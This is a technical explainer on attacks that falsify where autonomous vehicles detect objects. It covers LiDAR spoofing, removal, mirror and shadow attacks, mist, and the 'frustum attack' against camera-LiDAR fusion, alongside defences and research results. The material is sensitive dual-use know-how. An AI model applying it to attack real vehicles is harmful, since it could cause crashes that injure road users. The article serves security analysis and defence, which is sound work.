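# Translation and semantic-alteration attacks on autonomous-vehicle perception, and how they are detected

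## How a self-driving car locates objects, and three ways to falsify the result

A translation attack manipulates an autonomous vehicle's sensors, software or incoming messages so that the vehicle detects a real object in the wrong place. To the vehicle, the object's true position then looks empty and a false position looks occupied. Translation attacks are a type of semantic-alteration attack, which changes what objects a scene contains, where they are or how they relate to one another. Two other types have a longer research history: injections, which make a vehicle detect objects that do not exist (false positives), and removals, which make it miss real objects (false negatives).

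Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on LiDAR (laser ranging), radar, cameras and the data that vehicles exchange, mostly in simulation, on recorded drives or with test equipment. They have also proposed many ways to detect the attacks. Each attack corrupts some step in the process a vehicle uses to locate objects.

### From the van to the brake

Suppose a van 20 metres ahead of a self-driving car, in the same lane, slows down. Light from the van reaches the car's cameras, and the car's laser pulses and radio waves bounce off the van and return. Perception software turns these signals into a list of objects, each with a type, position and size. A tracker matches the van to its entries in earlier lists to estimate its speed. Prediction software extends that motion a few seconds ahead, a planner sets a lower speed for the car, and a controller applies the brake.

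Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on perception, point out that each stage here relies on the previous stage being correct. If the list puts the van at 35 metres, the planner plans for a van at 35 metres without measuring the distance again. But Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in a different survey with the same short title, stress that a sensor error does harm only if it survives the combination of sensors and all the later modules and changes how the vehicle moves. "Localization", which Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, list beside perception, planning and control as one of the four main modules, means finding the car's own position on a map rather than locating the objects around it.

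### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of light from each direction. In the simplest model of a camera, a point $X$ metres to the side, $Y$ metres down and $Z$ metres ahead lands in the image at

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z},$$

where $f$ is a constant of the lens. Only the ratios survive. A van 2 metres wide at 20 metres covers exactly as many pixels as a van 4 metres wide at 40 metres, so a single image fixes the direction of an object but not its distance. Software can still guess the distance, since vans 4 metres wide are rare, but it is a guess. *LET-3D-AP*, a 2022 paper on how to score camera-based detectors, calls the estimation of depth from one camera "intrinsically an ill-posed problem".

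The same paper, *LET-3D-AP* (2022), measures the consequences by splitting the detection error into two parts. Let $\vec g$ be the true centre of an object and $\vec p$ the detected centre, both measured from the camera, and let $\vec u_G$ be the direction from the camera to the object. The error $\vec e = \vec p - \vec g$ has a part along the line of sight, $(\vec e \cdot \vec u_G)\,\vec u_G$, and a sideways remainder. The paper models the first part as growing in proportion to distance and the second as roughly constant. When the scoring forgave errors along the line of sight of up to 10% of the distance (5 metres for an object 50 metres away), the best camera-based detectors could outscore popular LiDAR-based ones. So these detectors do find the objects, and their errors are mostly in distance. The frustum attack, which falsifies LiDAR data along the camera's line of sight, exploits this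 weakness in judging distance.

LiDAR measures distance directly. The sensor emits a laser pulse, times the reflection, and multiplies half the delay by the speed of light. For the van at 20 metres, the round trip takes about 133 nanoseconds, and each nanosecond corresponds to 15 centimetres of range. Sweeping the pulses across many angles produces a point cloud, a set of 3D positions on the surfaces around the car. Guesmi and Shafique report that such systems can reach over 200 metres, in sunlight or darkness, but the points are sparse and carry no colour or texture. In a widely used dataset, one car 25 metres away consists of 238 points, while the same car fills thousands of pixels in a photograph.

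Automotive radar transmits chirps, radio signals whose frequency rises steadily. It mixes the echo with the outgoing chirp to produce a beat signal, from which software computes the object's range and, through the Doppler effect, how fast the object is approaching or receding. Radar also measures azimuth, the horizontal direction, and works in fog and rain. Khan and colleagues note that its resolution, particularly in angle, is lower than that of cameras and LiDAR. Radar therefore measures an object's closing speed well but is less able to identify the object or locate its edges.

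Robotaxis now in service carry cameras, LiDAR and radar. Waymo (2024) announced a suite of 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars with overlapping views out to 500 metres. When the system entered fully autonomous operation, Waymo (2026) explained that its short-range LiDARs let the software attach accurate distances to camera imagery, which matters most near pedestrians and opening car doors. This division of labour is sensible, but it creates a security weakness. When the camera supplies an object's identity and direction and LiDAR alone supplies its distance, a single camera image provides no second distance measurement for detecting a false one. Radar can provide that measurement, as can a second camera view taken from far enough to the side.

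### Boxes, overlap and matching

Perception software reports each object as a bounding box. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) represents a 2D box in an image as $(u, v, h, w)$, its location, height and width in pixels. It represents a 3D box as $(x, y, z, h, w, l, \theta)$, which gives the object's position in metres, its height, width and length, and the angle it faces. Each box usually comes with a class label, such as "van", and a confidence score. A translation attack changes $x$, $y$ or $z$, sometimes with small changes to the other values.

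The standard measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union, or IoU. For 3D boxes $B_1$ and $B_2$,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(B_1,B_2)=\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(B_1\cap B_2)}{\mathrm{Vol}(B_1\cup B_2)},$$

and for 2D boxes areas replace volumes. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. The measure falls quickly. If a detector gets everything about a van 5 metres long right except that it places the van $d$ metres too far forward, the IoU is $(5-d)/(5+d)$: 0.67 for an error of 1 metre, 0.43 for 2 metres, and 0 from 5 metres on.

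To compare a 3D box from LiDAR with a 2D box from a camera, software first projects the 3D box into the image by applying the camera formula above to its eight corners and drawing the rectangle that encloses them. It then computes the IoU of the two rectangles. This comparison can miss a change in distance. If we treat the rear of the van as a flat square in the middle of the image and move the van from 20 to 25 metres away, the old and new 3D boxes do not overlap. In the image, however, the square shrinks to four fifths of its width, so the IoU of the old and new squares is 0.64. A rule that accepts any IoU above 0.5 would treat the displaced box as the same van.

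With several objects in view, the software must match LiDAR boxes to camera boxes. According to Hallyburton and Pajic, it usually fills a table with the IoU of every possible pair, finds the one-to-one pairing that fits best overall, in which each box has at most one partner, and discards pairs whose overlap is below a threshold. The one-to-one rule keeps the software from counting one van as two, and is also why researchers needed the term "translation attack".

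### Three places to combine camera and LiDAR

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene, and it can happen at different points between the raw signal and the track. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three designs.

In cascaded fusion, detections from one sensor guide the processing of the other sensor's data. *Frustum PointNets for 3D Object Detection from RGB-D Data* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2017) is the classic example. An image detector draws a 2D box around the van. The box gives the van's direction but not its distance, so it corresponds to a frustum, a truncated pyramid of space that widens away from the camera. The software collects the LiDAR points inside the frustum, a neural network labels each point as part of the van or not, and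 further networks fit a 3D box around the van's points. The frustum may also contain a bicycle in front of the van and a wall behind it, so the network has to choose which object's points to keep. The design assumes that "each frustum contains exactly one object of interest".

Feature-level fusion merges the data earlier. Networks compress the image and the point cloud into arrays of learned numbers, the system combines these arrays, and a single detector produces boxes from the result. Such a system does not need to produce separate lists of camera and LiDAR objects, so comparing the two sensors' detections requires running extra detectors.

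The third design runs a complete detector on each sensor's data and combines the resulting boxes, often inside the tracker. Hallyburton and colleagues call this integrated semantic fusion and include Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in this group. *EagerMOT* (2021), for example, projects each 3D box into the image, pairs it greedily with the 2D box it overlaps most, and passes the fused objects to the tracker. It can also update a track from a detection by only one sensor. This makes the tracker more robust when a camera is dazzled or a distant car returns too few LiDAR points, but it also means the system can accept an object without agreement between the sensors.

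Guesmi and Shafique write that learned fusion is often more accurate, while fixed rules are more modular and easier to interpret. Researchers have studied the security of fusion less than one would expect, given how heavily designers rely on redundancy. Khan and colleagues found that most of the 48 studies they reviewed attacked one sensor in isolation and only a few attacked the fusion step.

### The tracker and its gate

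A single list of boxes is noisy and doesn't show how objects have moved, so the tracker adds that history. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (Chiu, Prioletti and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical tracker built on a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from imperfect measurements. For each object, the filter keeps the seven numbers that define its 3D box and four rates of change, one for each of the three coordinates and one for the angle. It also keeps a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how uncertain those eleven numbers are. The tracker performs four steps for each new frame.

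1. Prediction. The filter moves the object forward at its current velocity and enlarges $\Sigma$, since the object may have braked or turned in the meantime.
2. Comparison. For a new detection $\mathbf o$ and a predicted detection $\hat{\mathbf o}$, the tracker computes the Mahalanobis distance $m=\sqrt{(\mathbf o-\hat{\mathbf o})^{T}S^{-1}(\mathbf o-\hat{\mathbf o})}$. Here $S$ adds the uncertainty of the prediction to the usual error of the detector, so $m$ expresses the gap in units of the error that one would normally see.
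3. Matching. The tracker pairs detections with tracks one to one, the closest pairs first, and rejects any pair whose distance exceeds a cut-off. This cut-off is the gate.
4. Update. The filter moves each matched track part of the way towards its detection, further if the prediction was uncertain and less far if the detector is.

When a detection belongs to no existing track, Chiu and colleagues start a new one only after matches in three consecutive frames. They end a track after two consecutive frames without a match.

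In their tracking tests, Hallyburton and colleagues fed detections to the filter five times a second and set the gate to pass 99% of genuine detections. In one dimension, that is about 2.6 standard deviations. If the expected error along the road is half a metre, the gate would accept a detection of the van 1 metre from its predicted position but reject one 15 metres away. The tracker would drop the rejected detection and continue the old track from its prediction for a frame or so.

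The gate stops sudden jumps. The largest displacement it lets through depends on the uncertainty in $S$, and designers have good reasons not to make that limit too small. Chiu and colleagues compared their distance measure with the older method of matching by 3D IoU, which gives zero for boxes that do not overlap and so loses a pedestrian or a car that has accelerated sharply. On the nuScenes recordings, their tracker scored 56.1 on a standard measure of tracking accuracy. With IoU matching, it scored 52.7 at the most lenient threshold and 43.9 at the strictest. For pedestrians, the strictest threshold cut the score from 75.5 to 21.6. A tracker that tolerates displaced boxes works better in ordinary traffic, and any gate tight enough to stop small falsifications would lose some of that accuracy.

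### False positive, false negative, translation

Return to the van at 20 metres. An attacker can falsify what the car detects in three ways.

A false positive is a detected object that does not exist. For example, the list might contain the van at 20 metres and also a car at 8 metres, where the road is empty. The self-driving car will probably brake hard or change lanes suddenly, which risks a collision with traffic behind or alongside it.

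In a false negative, the system fails to detect a real object. If a van is missing from the list, the planner treats the lane as free, and the car may drive into the van.

In a translation, the list still contains one van, but in the wrong place, which can cause an unnecessary stop or a collision depending on the direction of the shift. If the van appears at 8 metres, the car may brake as hard as it would for an invented obstacle. If it appears at 35 metres, the gap looks comfortable, and the car may hold its speed or accelerate towards the real van. If it appears in the next lane, the car's own lane looks clear.

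A translation is a false positive plus a false negative. Hallyburton and colleagues introduced a third term for this combination because in some fusion systems creating the false object also removes the real one. In the cascaded design, the camera's one box around the van produces one frustum, which produces one 3D box. If false LiDAR points cause the network to fit that box at 35 metres, no box is left for the van at 20. A detector that uses LiDAR alone can report both the real van and the false one. In designs that fuse finished boxes, the result depends on how the software handles a LiDAR box when its camera box has been matched to another LiDAR box.

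The pairing also explains why a translation is harder to notice than either of its halves alone. An invented car in an empty lane has no match in the camera image, and a van removed from the LiDAR detections still has a camera box, which now matches no LiDAR detection. Either mismatch can serve as a warning. After a well-placed translation, the number and type of objects are correct, and the camera's genuine detection of the van appears to confirm the false position.

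Published measurements often don't distinguish a moved object from an unrelated phantom and miss. In the usual scoring, as *LET-3D-AP* describes it, an evaluator matches detections to true objects, then counts every unmatched detection as a false positive and every unmatched object as a false negative. A van that has moved 10 metres adds one of each, as an unrelated phantom and miss would. The KITTI and Waymo benchmarks match by 3D IoU, while nuScenes matches by the distance between centres, so the same displaced box can count as an error in one benchmark and a correct detection in another. *AdROD* (2026), a study of robust camera-based detection, counts an attack as successful if the object is missing, misclassified or "poorly localized (i.e., low IoU)". That is reasonable for judging a detector's quality, but the resulting attack success rate doesn't measure how often objects moved. Hallyburton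 and colleagues define a translation outcome as the box moving "by some distance", with no minimum. Their definition therefore includes a half-metre shift, which would be ordinary detector error at long range but serious beside a cyclist.

### What makes an alteration semantic

Most research on attacks against neural networks concerns small perturbations. The attacker adds a pattern $\delta$ to the input and keeps its size, measured by an $L_p$ norm, within a bound: $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. With $p=\infty$, for instance, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. A human viewer still sees the same van, but the network's output changes. Such attacks have had limited practical effect against object detectors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) notes that detectors are generally more robust to tiny pixel changes than image classifiers.

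Hallyburton and Pajic argue that security analysis has relied too heavily on this kind of noise, which they contrast with attacks that alter the semantic structure of a scene. Moving the van's LiDAR points back by 15 metres changes each point by far more than any small bound allows, yet the result is still an ordinary point cloud of a van. A detector that reports a van at the new position has correctly read false data. The move can also change relations between objects, so that a van that stood in front of a truck now appears behind it. Checks based on scene graphs, which describe a scene as objects and the relations between them, aim to find such changes.

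The phrase "semantic attack" has at least two other uses, and evidence about one does not apply to the others. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies it to rotations and shifts of a vehicle that change the image and the point cloud together. The car in front has actually turned or is further away, and both sensors record this accurately, but the detector may miss the car or misplace its box. The correct output therefore matches the sensor data, whereas after a translation attack it does not.

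Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, use "semantic attacks" to mean plausible changes in appearance, such as shadows or a wet road surface, that leave the road layout unchanged. They used an image-generating model to search for such changes and tested them on software that maps lane dividers and road boundaries from camera images. The changes suppressed 57.7% of road-boundary detections. In a second experiment, they produced detections of boundaries that did not exist, which caused a planner to stop unnecessarily in 33% of cases. Three standard filters against adversarial noise restored 54% to 81% of the detections suppressed by a conventional pixel attack, but only 19% to 36% of those suppressed by the altered scenes. Judged by their outcomes, these attacks are injection and removal, applied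 to the road instead of the traffic on it. Here, though, the detector misreads a truthful image, so better training could in principle help. Below, "semantic alteration" refers to the outcome, a change in which objects the vehicle detects, where it places them or how they relate to each other.

### Routes open to an attacker

An attacker can reach these outcomes by four main routes.

- Signals sent to a sensor: a laser or radio transmitter outside the vehicle adds false returns to those that the sensor receives from real surfaces.
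- Physical objects: Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, for example, designed posters that resemble road surface and cause a camera-based detector to report objects where there are none.
- Compromised firmware: malicious code inside the sensor or the software behind it alters the measurements before perception receives them, a possibility that *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) studies for LiDAR.
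- False messages from a trusted participant: where vehicles and roadside units share what they detect, one of them can send fabricated data under a valid identity.

The routes differ greatly in what they require of an attacker. A transmitter needs a line of sight to the sensor and can produce only a limited number of false points, whereas code inside the sensor can rewrite every point in the cloud. Hallyburton and Pajic do not specify a route in their analysis. They assume that the attacker can change any part of an existing bounding box, within limits of plausibility: a vehicle must stay on the ground, and its volume must stay within the range of real vehicles. This assumption favors the attacker, since a roadside laser may not be able to produce every displacement it permits. It still suits the study of detection, because a check that compares boxes, tracks or relations receives the same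 false box whichever route the attacker used.

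## Adding and removing objects in LiDAR data

Since a LiDAR sensor judges distance by the arrival time of light, a well-timed pulse from an outside laser can produce a point where nothing stands. Many sensors have no reliable way to check where the light came from. The direction of the point is harder to choose, because the sensor assigns each return to the direction in which it has just fired. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, therefore describe a false point as sliding along its own beam:

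$$x' = x + \delta\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

Here $x$ is the position the attacker intended, measured from the sensor, $x'$ is the position the sensor records, and $\delta$ is the total timing error converted to metres. Against one older sensor, the typical error was about 10 centimetres for each point, plus about 35 centimetres for the whole pattern from one frame to the next, which is small enough for an attacker to draw the back of a car.

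### How a few false points become a car

False points do no harm unless a detector identifies them as an object, which was hard to achieve at first. Early equipment could place about 10 points. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Yulong Cao and colleagues raised this to about 100, of which about 60 were stable. When they added such points to recorded drives and ran the data through Apollo's perception software, it detected no obstacle from simple patterns such as a false wall.

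They then assumed that the attacker knew the detection network completely (a "white-box" attack) and used optimisation to find an arrangement of points that the laser could produce and that would raise the network's score for an obstacle about 5 metres ahead. Optimisation alone succeeded only 30% of the time, because it often got stuck in arrangements that no small change could improve. Sampling many starting positions before optimising raised the rate to about 75%. In simulation, the resulting obstacles made a moving car brake hard and kept a waiting car stationary at a junction.

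In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) made 20 such arrangements that fooled a later version of Apollo, but none of them fooled two other detectors, PointPillars and PointRCNN. A real nearby car returns about 2,000 points, yet 60 points could pass for one. Sun and colleagues attribute this to occlusion. A car mostly hidden behind another car returns very few points, so detectors learn to recognize cars from only a few points. But the detectors they tested did not learn to require that something be blocking the view of such a car.

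An attacker who knows this does not need access to the network. Sun and colleagues took the point patterns of partly hidden cars and placed them 5 to 8 metres ahead, where nothing blocked the view. On about 15,000 samples from the KITTI recordings, 60 points were generally enough for a success rate of over 80% against all three detectors, and their equipment could place up to 200. Defenders can check whether anything is blocking the view of the apparent car, which is the idea behind a defence called CARLO.

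### How a real object disappears

An attacker's laser can also remove real points. Many LiDARs keep only the strongest return from each pulse, so a strong false return replaces the true one. Driving software also discards points very close to the sensor. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) placed false returns inside this discarded zone. These replaced a pedestrian's real points, and the software then deleted the false ones, so the detector received a point cloud with a hole where the pedestrian was. With the target car driving at 5 km/h, the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points in 92.7% of cases.

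A cruder method floods the sensor with so many pulses that its points appear at random distances. The attacker doesn't need to match the sensor's timing. When Sato and colleagues used this "high-frequency removal" on five real vehicles at once, Apollo's detector missed all five for over 10 seconds.

This kind of removal should be easier to detect than to undo. Sato and colleagues point out that the scattered points resemble salt-and-pepper noise, which rarely occurs otherwise. But *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that the point cloud has no structure left from which to recover the scene, and instead uses the full waveform, a more complete record of the light the sensor received.

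### Which sensor features resist spoofing

Almost all the early work used the same LiDAR model. Sato and colleagues studied nine models and found that this older one was unusually easy to attack. With better equipment, they injected more than 6,000 false points into its data, enough to form a complete car. Of the seven sensors on which they measured injection, it was the only one where they could choose the pattern of the injected points.

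Two features of newer sensors made the difference, and manufacturers had added both to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other.

The first defence is timing randomization, in which the sensor varies when it fires. An attacker who misjudges the firing time by 10 nanoseconds misplaces a fake point by 1.5 metres. Since the error changes from pulse to pulse, the fake points scatter and no longer form the outline of a car. Across five detectors trained on KITTI, injection succeeded 80% to 100% of the time without randomization and 16% to 34% on average with it.

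However, the protection depended heavily on the detector's training data. Sato and colleagues tested the same design, PointPillars, with five sets of training data:

| Training data | Injection success, no randomization | Average with randomization |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo (private data) | 88% | 10% |

The Lyft and nuScenes versions could detect a car from as few as 10 points, so even a badly scattered fake car could fool them. The same sensitivity made them much better than the Waymo and Apollo versions at resisting removal attacks. Tuning a detector to resist one attack may therefore make it more vulnerable to the other.

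Sato and colleagues recommend as much randomness as possible, but not all their results support this. For PointPillars trained on KITTI, injection succeeded 2% of the time when the points scattered with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and 60% of the time when they scattered by up to 191 metres in either direction. The success criterion may partly explain this, since any overlap between a detected box and the intended car counted as an injection.

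Conversely, a removal attack counted as successful if no detected box overlapped the real car. A car detected 10 metres from its true position would therefore count as removed, so the removal figures may include some translations.

The second feature is pulse fingerprinting, in which the sensor appears to send pulses in pairs with a particular gap and reject returns that lack it. Random pulses sometimes matched the gap, and about 100 false points got through. These were enough to form a sparse car, so fingerprinting at that level reduced injection success by only 3% on average. It reduced removal success by an average of 63%, because most of the real object's points survived.

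The difference was even clearer in a driving simulator, where a car travelling at 40 km/h approached a stationary sedan and high-frequency removal began at a set distance. When that distance was 18 metres, the car hit the sedan in all 10 trials with each of the three sensors that lacked fingerprinting, but never with the sensor that had it.

A more elaborate fingerprint would be harder for an attacker to match, but eye safety limits the laser's total power. If the sensor splits each measurement into $N$ pulses, each pulse gets $1/N$ of the power and the range falls to roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its original value, so four pulses would halve it.

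### Attacks on moving cars

The attacker must keep the laser on a small sensor on the roof of a moving car. The fastest target in earlier removal tests moved at 5 km/h, which left reasonable doubt about whether these attacks would work outside the laboratory. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a private road with a car approaching at up to 60 km/h. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres away and was meant to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane.

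With the car travelling at 60 km/h and using a LiDAR without fingerprinting, the removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian, about its braking distance. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian 76% to 100% of the time over the same stretch of road.

The results are harder to interpret for a modified attack designed to overcome fingerprinting. At 60 km/h, it succeeded every time beyond 40 metres and half the time between 20 and 30 metres. But at 20 to 30 metres, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without any attack. If every miss counts as a success, the success rate would be about half even with the laser switched off. The evidence is better at 40 to 50 metres, where the detector found the pedestrian 70% of the time without an attack. In a separate outdoor test with a stationary sensor, the modified attack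 hid a car 12 metres away 98% of the time, so it can defeat fingerprinting under easier conditions.

Injection at 60 km/h also worked, but on an older sensor with predictable timing. About 1,000 points of a false wall appeared when the car was 20 to 30 metres from it.

Sato and colleagues then attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. At up to 5 km/h, the vehicle hit an inflatable car; without the attack, it had stopped 7 metres short. At 15 km/h, the attack made it stop for a wall that didn't exist. Nobody has demonstrated a complete attack at road speed, from firing the laser to causing a crash, and the tests did not include the proprietary LiDARs on Waymo's cars. Still, I would no longer consider the difficulty of aiming the laser much of a defence.

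### Mirrors, shadows and mist

Other attacks need no transmitter. The simplest uses a mirror to redirect the sensor's own pulses. If a pulse travels 10 metres to a roadside mirror, then 6 metres to a parked car, and returns the same way, the sensor records a point 16 metres away in the direction of the mirror. The parked car then appears both behind the mirror and in its real place.

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to add and remove objects. A mirror in front of a traffic cone made the cone disappear from a stationary car's point cloud at all four angles tested. In the tests of adding objects, run at 8 km/h or less, larger mirrors produced denser phantom objects, the largest about the size and shape of a vehicle. On a test vehicle running Autoware, a phantom led to false emergency braking.

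Pulse fingerprinting does not help here because every pulse is genuine. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, look for the mirror instead. Their software finds large flat surfaces and tests the points beyond each one. It checks whether the points lie within the surface's outline, where an opaque board should block any direct view, and whether they are unusually dim, as they would be after two reflections. On recordings of the earlier attack, it removed 96.31% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of other points. It does not address mirrors that hide objects.

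*Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) presents Shadow Hack, an attack that creates a false object by removing points from the LiDAR data. A mirror sheet laid flat on the road deflects the LiDAR's pulses, leaving a gap in the points from the road surface. Real cars leave similar gaps behind them, and some detectors respond to the gap by reporting a car.

The likely cause is again the training data. KITTI's annotators labelled cars they could see in the camera image even when the LiDAR had barely registered them. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 contain no LiDAR points and about a tenth contain 10 or fewer. A detector trained on these labels can learn to detect a car in an empty patch if the surroundings are right.

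In simulation, PointPillars reported a false car every time at distances between 11 and 21 metres. In physical tests, it did so 100% of the time at 10 metres and 98% at 15 metres. A similar detector, SECOND-IoU, reached 98% at 10 metres. The effective distance varied with the sensor because it depends on how far apart the beams strike the road. Kobayashi and colleagues say a car travelling at 60 km/h needs 27 metres to brake, so a false car that first appears at 21 metres means an emergency stop.

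The attack never worked on PointRCNN, which builds its boxes from points that it has classified as part of an object, because a gap contains no such points. The two vulnerable detectors also ran with the toolbox's default confidence threshold of 0.1, which is low. The result is therefore strong for one family of detectors trained on KITTI, but much less certain for a commercial system with different labels and a higher threshold.

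Mist and smoke can hide a real vehicle from a LiDAR-based detector. In *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues placed a LiDAR 10 metres from a parked vehicle, recorded mist and smoke around it, and trained a network to generate similar point clouds. They then added these to vehicles in KITTI and nuScenes recordings and deleted any points that the mist or smoke would have blocked. The attack's success rate ranged from 76% to 95% across 12 combinations of detector and dataset. They did not test the attack on a road, and they searched for the placement and density that worked best, so real mist or smoke drifting across a road would probably hide vehicles less often.

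### False objects with no match in the camera image

Most of the detectors above used LiDAR alone. A camera should show that the road is empty where an attacker has added a false car, and Hallyburton and colleagues tested whether camera-LiDAR fusion uses this information. They repeated the attack by Sun and colleagues with 10 to 200 points, assuming that the attacker could not interfere with the camera. They call this kind of attack naive because it places the false object without regard to what the camera records.

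The attack worked well at close range against three LiDAR-only detectors. It generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four camera-LiDAR models (Frustum PointNets, Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD), even with no defence added.

The first two use cascaded fusion, so the network that fits 3D boxes never receives the false car's points unless there is a camera box around it. AVOD merges camera and LiDAR features without strictly requiring a camera box, but it also resisted the attack.

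EPNET, which also merges features, did not. Hallyburton and colleagues think this is because it reports so many false objects anyway. Nearly 40% of its detections on unattacked data were false, and it produced 2.2 times as many false positives as AVOD. Their explanation seems plausible to me, though comparing a few models can't settle it. At the least, EPNET's result means that adding a camera only helps if the fusion model gives the camera's evidence enough weight to reject what LiDAR alone supports.

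Fusion protects much less against removing objects than against adding them. When Cao and colleagues deleted an obstacle's LiDAR points, detection rates fell by between 43% and 76% in three fusion models, including Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD, which had rejected nearly all the false cars. In a cascaded design, the image detector still draws a box around the pedestrian, but the frustum behind it no longer contains the points needed to fit a 3D box. Requiring both sensors to support an object keeps out false cars but can also discard real pedestrians.

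To get a false object past such a rule, an attacker needs a matching camera detection, which a laser aimed at the LiDAR can't create. But the attacker can use the camera's bounding box around a real vehicle by placing the false points in the same direction as that vehicle, nearer or farther away.

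## Moving an object along the camera's line of sight

In what Hallyburton and colleagues named the "frustum attack", an attacker places false LiDAR points in front of or behind a real vehicle. The attack leaves the camera untouched and requires no knowledge of the autonomous car's software, only the real vehicle's approximate location.

Creating a phantom on an empty road takes much more work than a frustum attack, in which the camera detects a real object. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), the attacker has to add false points to the LiDAR data and also project light onto a surface, so that the camera detects the same object in the same direction at the same moment.

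*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) uses the name "frustum attack" for a different method. It divides a LiDAR's view of an object into wedges one degree wide, called frustums, and deletes or shifts the points in the wedges that matter most to a detector. The attack aims to hide cars and pedestrians from detectors that use LiDAR alone, so its success rates measure how often it hides objects rather than translates them.

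### Many distances, one place in the image

In the camera formula, a point's position in the image depends only on the ratios $X/Z$ and $Y/Z$. Moving the point along its line of sight leaves both ratios unchanged, so every point on that line lands on the same pixel. *GeoUniPR* (2026), which projects LiDAR points into camera images to recognize places, also notes that several 3D points can fall on one pixel.

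A LiDAR point anywhere in a car's frustum projects into the camera's box around that car. If the car is 25 metres away and an attacker adds a cluster of points 32 metres away in the same direction, the cluster passes any test that checks only whether LiDAR points fall inside the box.

In practice, the LiDAR and the camera are in slightly different places, so a point moved along a LiDAR beam shifts slightly in the camera image. With a LiDAR half a metre above the camera, moving a point from 20 to 40 metres changes its direction from the camera by about 0.7 degrees. A van 2 metres high spans nearly 6 degrees at 20 metres, so most of the moved points would stay inside its box in the image.

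Engineers still build systems that take an object's distance from the LiDAR points inside its camera box. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes one that projects the LiDAR points into the image, keeps those that land inside a camera box, and uses a selected distance to convert the box into a 3D position. How easily an attacker could shift that position depends on how the software selects the distance. Suppose a box contains 238 points from a real car at 25 metres and 20 false ones at 32 metres. The median distance stays at about 25 metres. If the software instead used the nearest point, a single false return at 15 metres would place the car there. A neural network that fits a 3D box learns how to choose between clusters, and its designers can't tell in advance which one it will choose.

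### How far a box can move

A stricter test projects the whole 3D box from LiDAR into the image and measures its overlap with the camera's box. Hallyburton and Pajic asked how far an attacker could move an object and still pass. They wrote the attack as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\bar d_1,\bar d_2,\ldots}\ \sum_j \left\|\bar p_j - p_j\right\|$$

subject to

$$\mathrm{IoU}\!\left(d_i^{2D},\ \mathrm{project}(\bar d_j^{3D})\right) \ge \zeta_{\min}, \qquad V_{\min} \le \bar h_j\,\bar l_j\,\bar w_j \le V_{\max}.$$

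Here $p_j$ is the position of the $j$-th 3D detection before the attack and $\bar p_j$ is its position afterwards. The attacker chooses the falsified boxes $\bar d_j$ to maximize the total displacement. The first constraint requires each falsified box, once projected into the image, to overlap its unaltered camera box $d_i^{2D}$ by at least $\zeta_{\min}$, so that the software keeps pairing the two. The second constraint keeps each box's volume plausible. Hallyburton and Pajic give 150 cubic metres as the volume of a semi-truck.

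The reported displacements exceed 40 metres with an IoU above 0.9, which is a very strict threshold. If two boxes of equal size differ only by a sideways shift, an IoU of 0.9 allows a shift of about 5% of their width, or about 9 centimetres for a car 1.8 metres wide. Ordinary detector error can easily exceed that, so a real system would have to accept looser matches.

An example shows where so much room along the line of sight comes from. Suppose a car 1.6 metres high, 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long is 40 metres ahead, and treat it as the flat rectangle of its rear. When one rectangle is centred inside another of the same shape, their IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger. At an IoU of 0.9, the smaller rectangle is therefore $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$ times as high and wide as the larger one. Size in the image is proportional to real size divided by distance, so a box that keeps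 the car's real size can move back only to $40/0.949 \approx 42$ metres.

To move the object further, the attacker has to enlarge the box. At 80 metres, everything looks half as big, so the box needs to be about 1.9 times as large in each dimension. Its volume rises from 13 to about 88.5 cubic metres, still well below the truck-sized limit of 150. But the box is now 3.4 metres wide, which is wider than any ordinary road vehicle. With a width limit of 2.6 metres, the box can grow by a factor of only 1.44, and the largest displacement falls from over 40 metres to about 21.

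The road imposes another limit. If the camera sits 1.6 metres above a flat road, the enlarged box at 80 metres would extend about 1.5 metres below the surface. A more distant vehicle that is still on the road has its wheels higher in the image, so the bottom edges of the two boxes no longer line up. Hallyburton and Pajic list limits on each dimension of the box and require vehicles to stay roughly on the ground, but their equation includes only the limit on volume.

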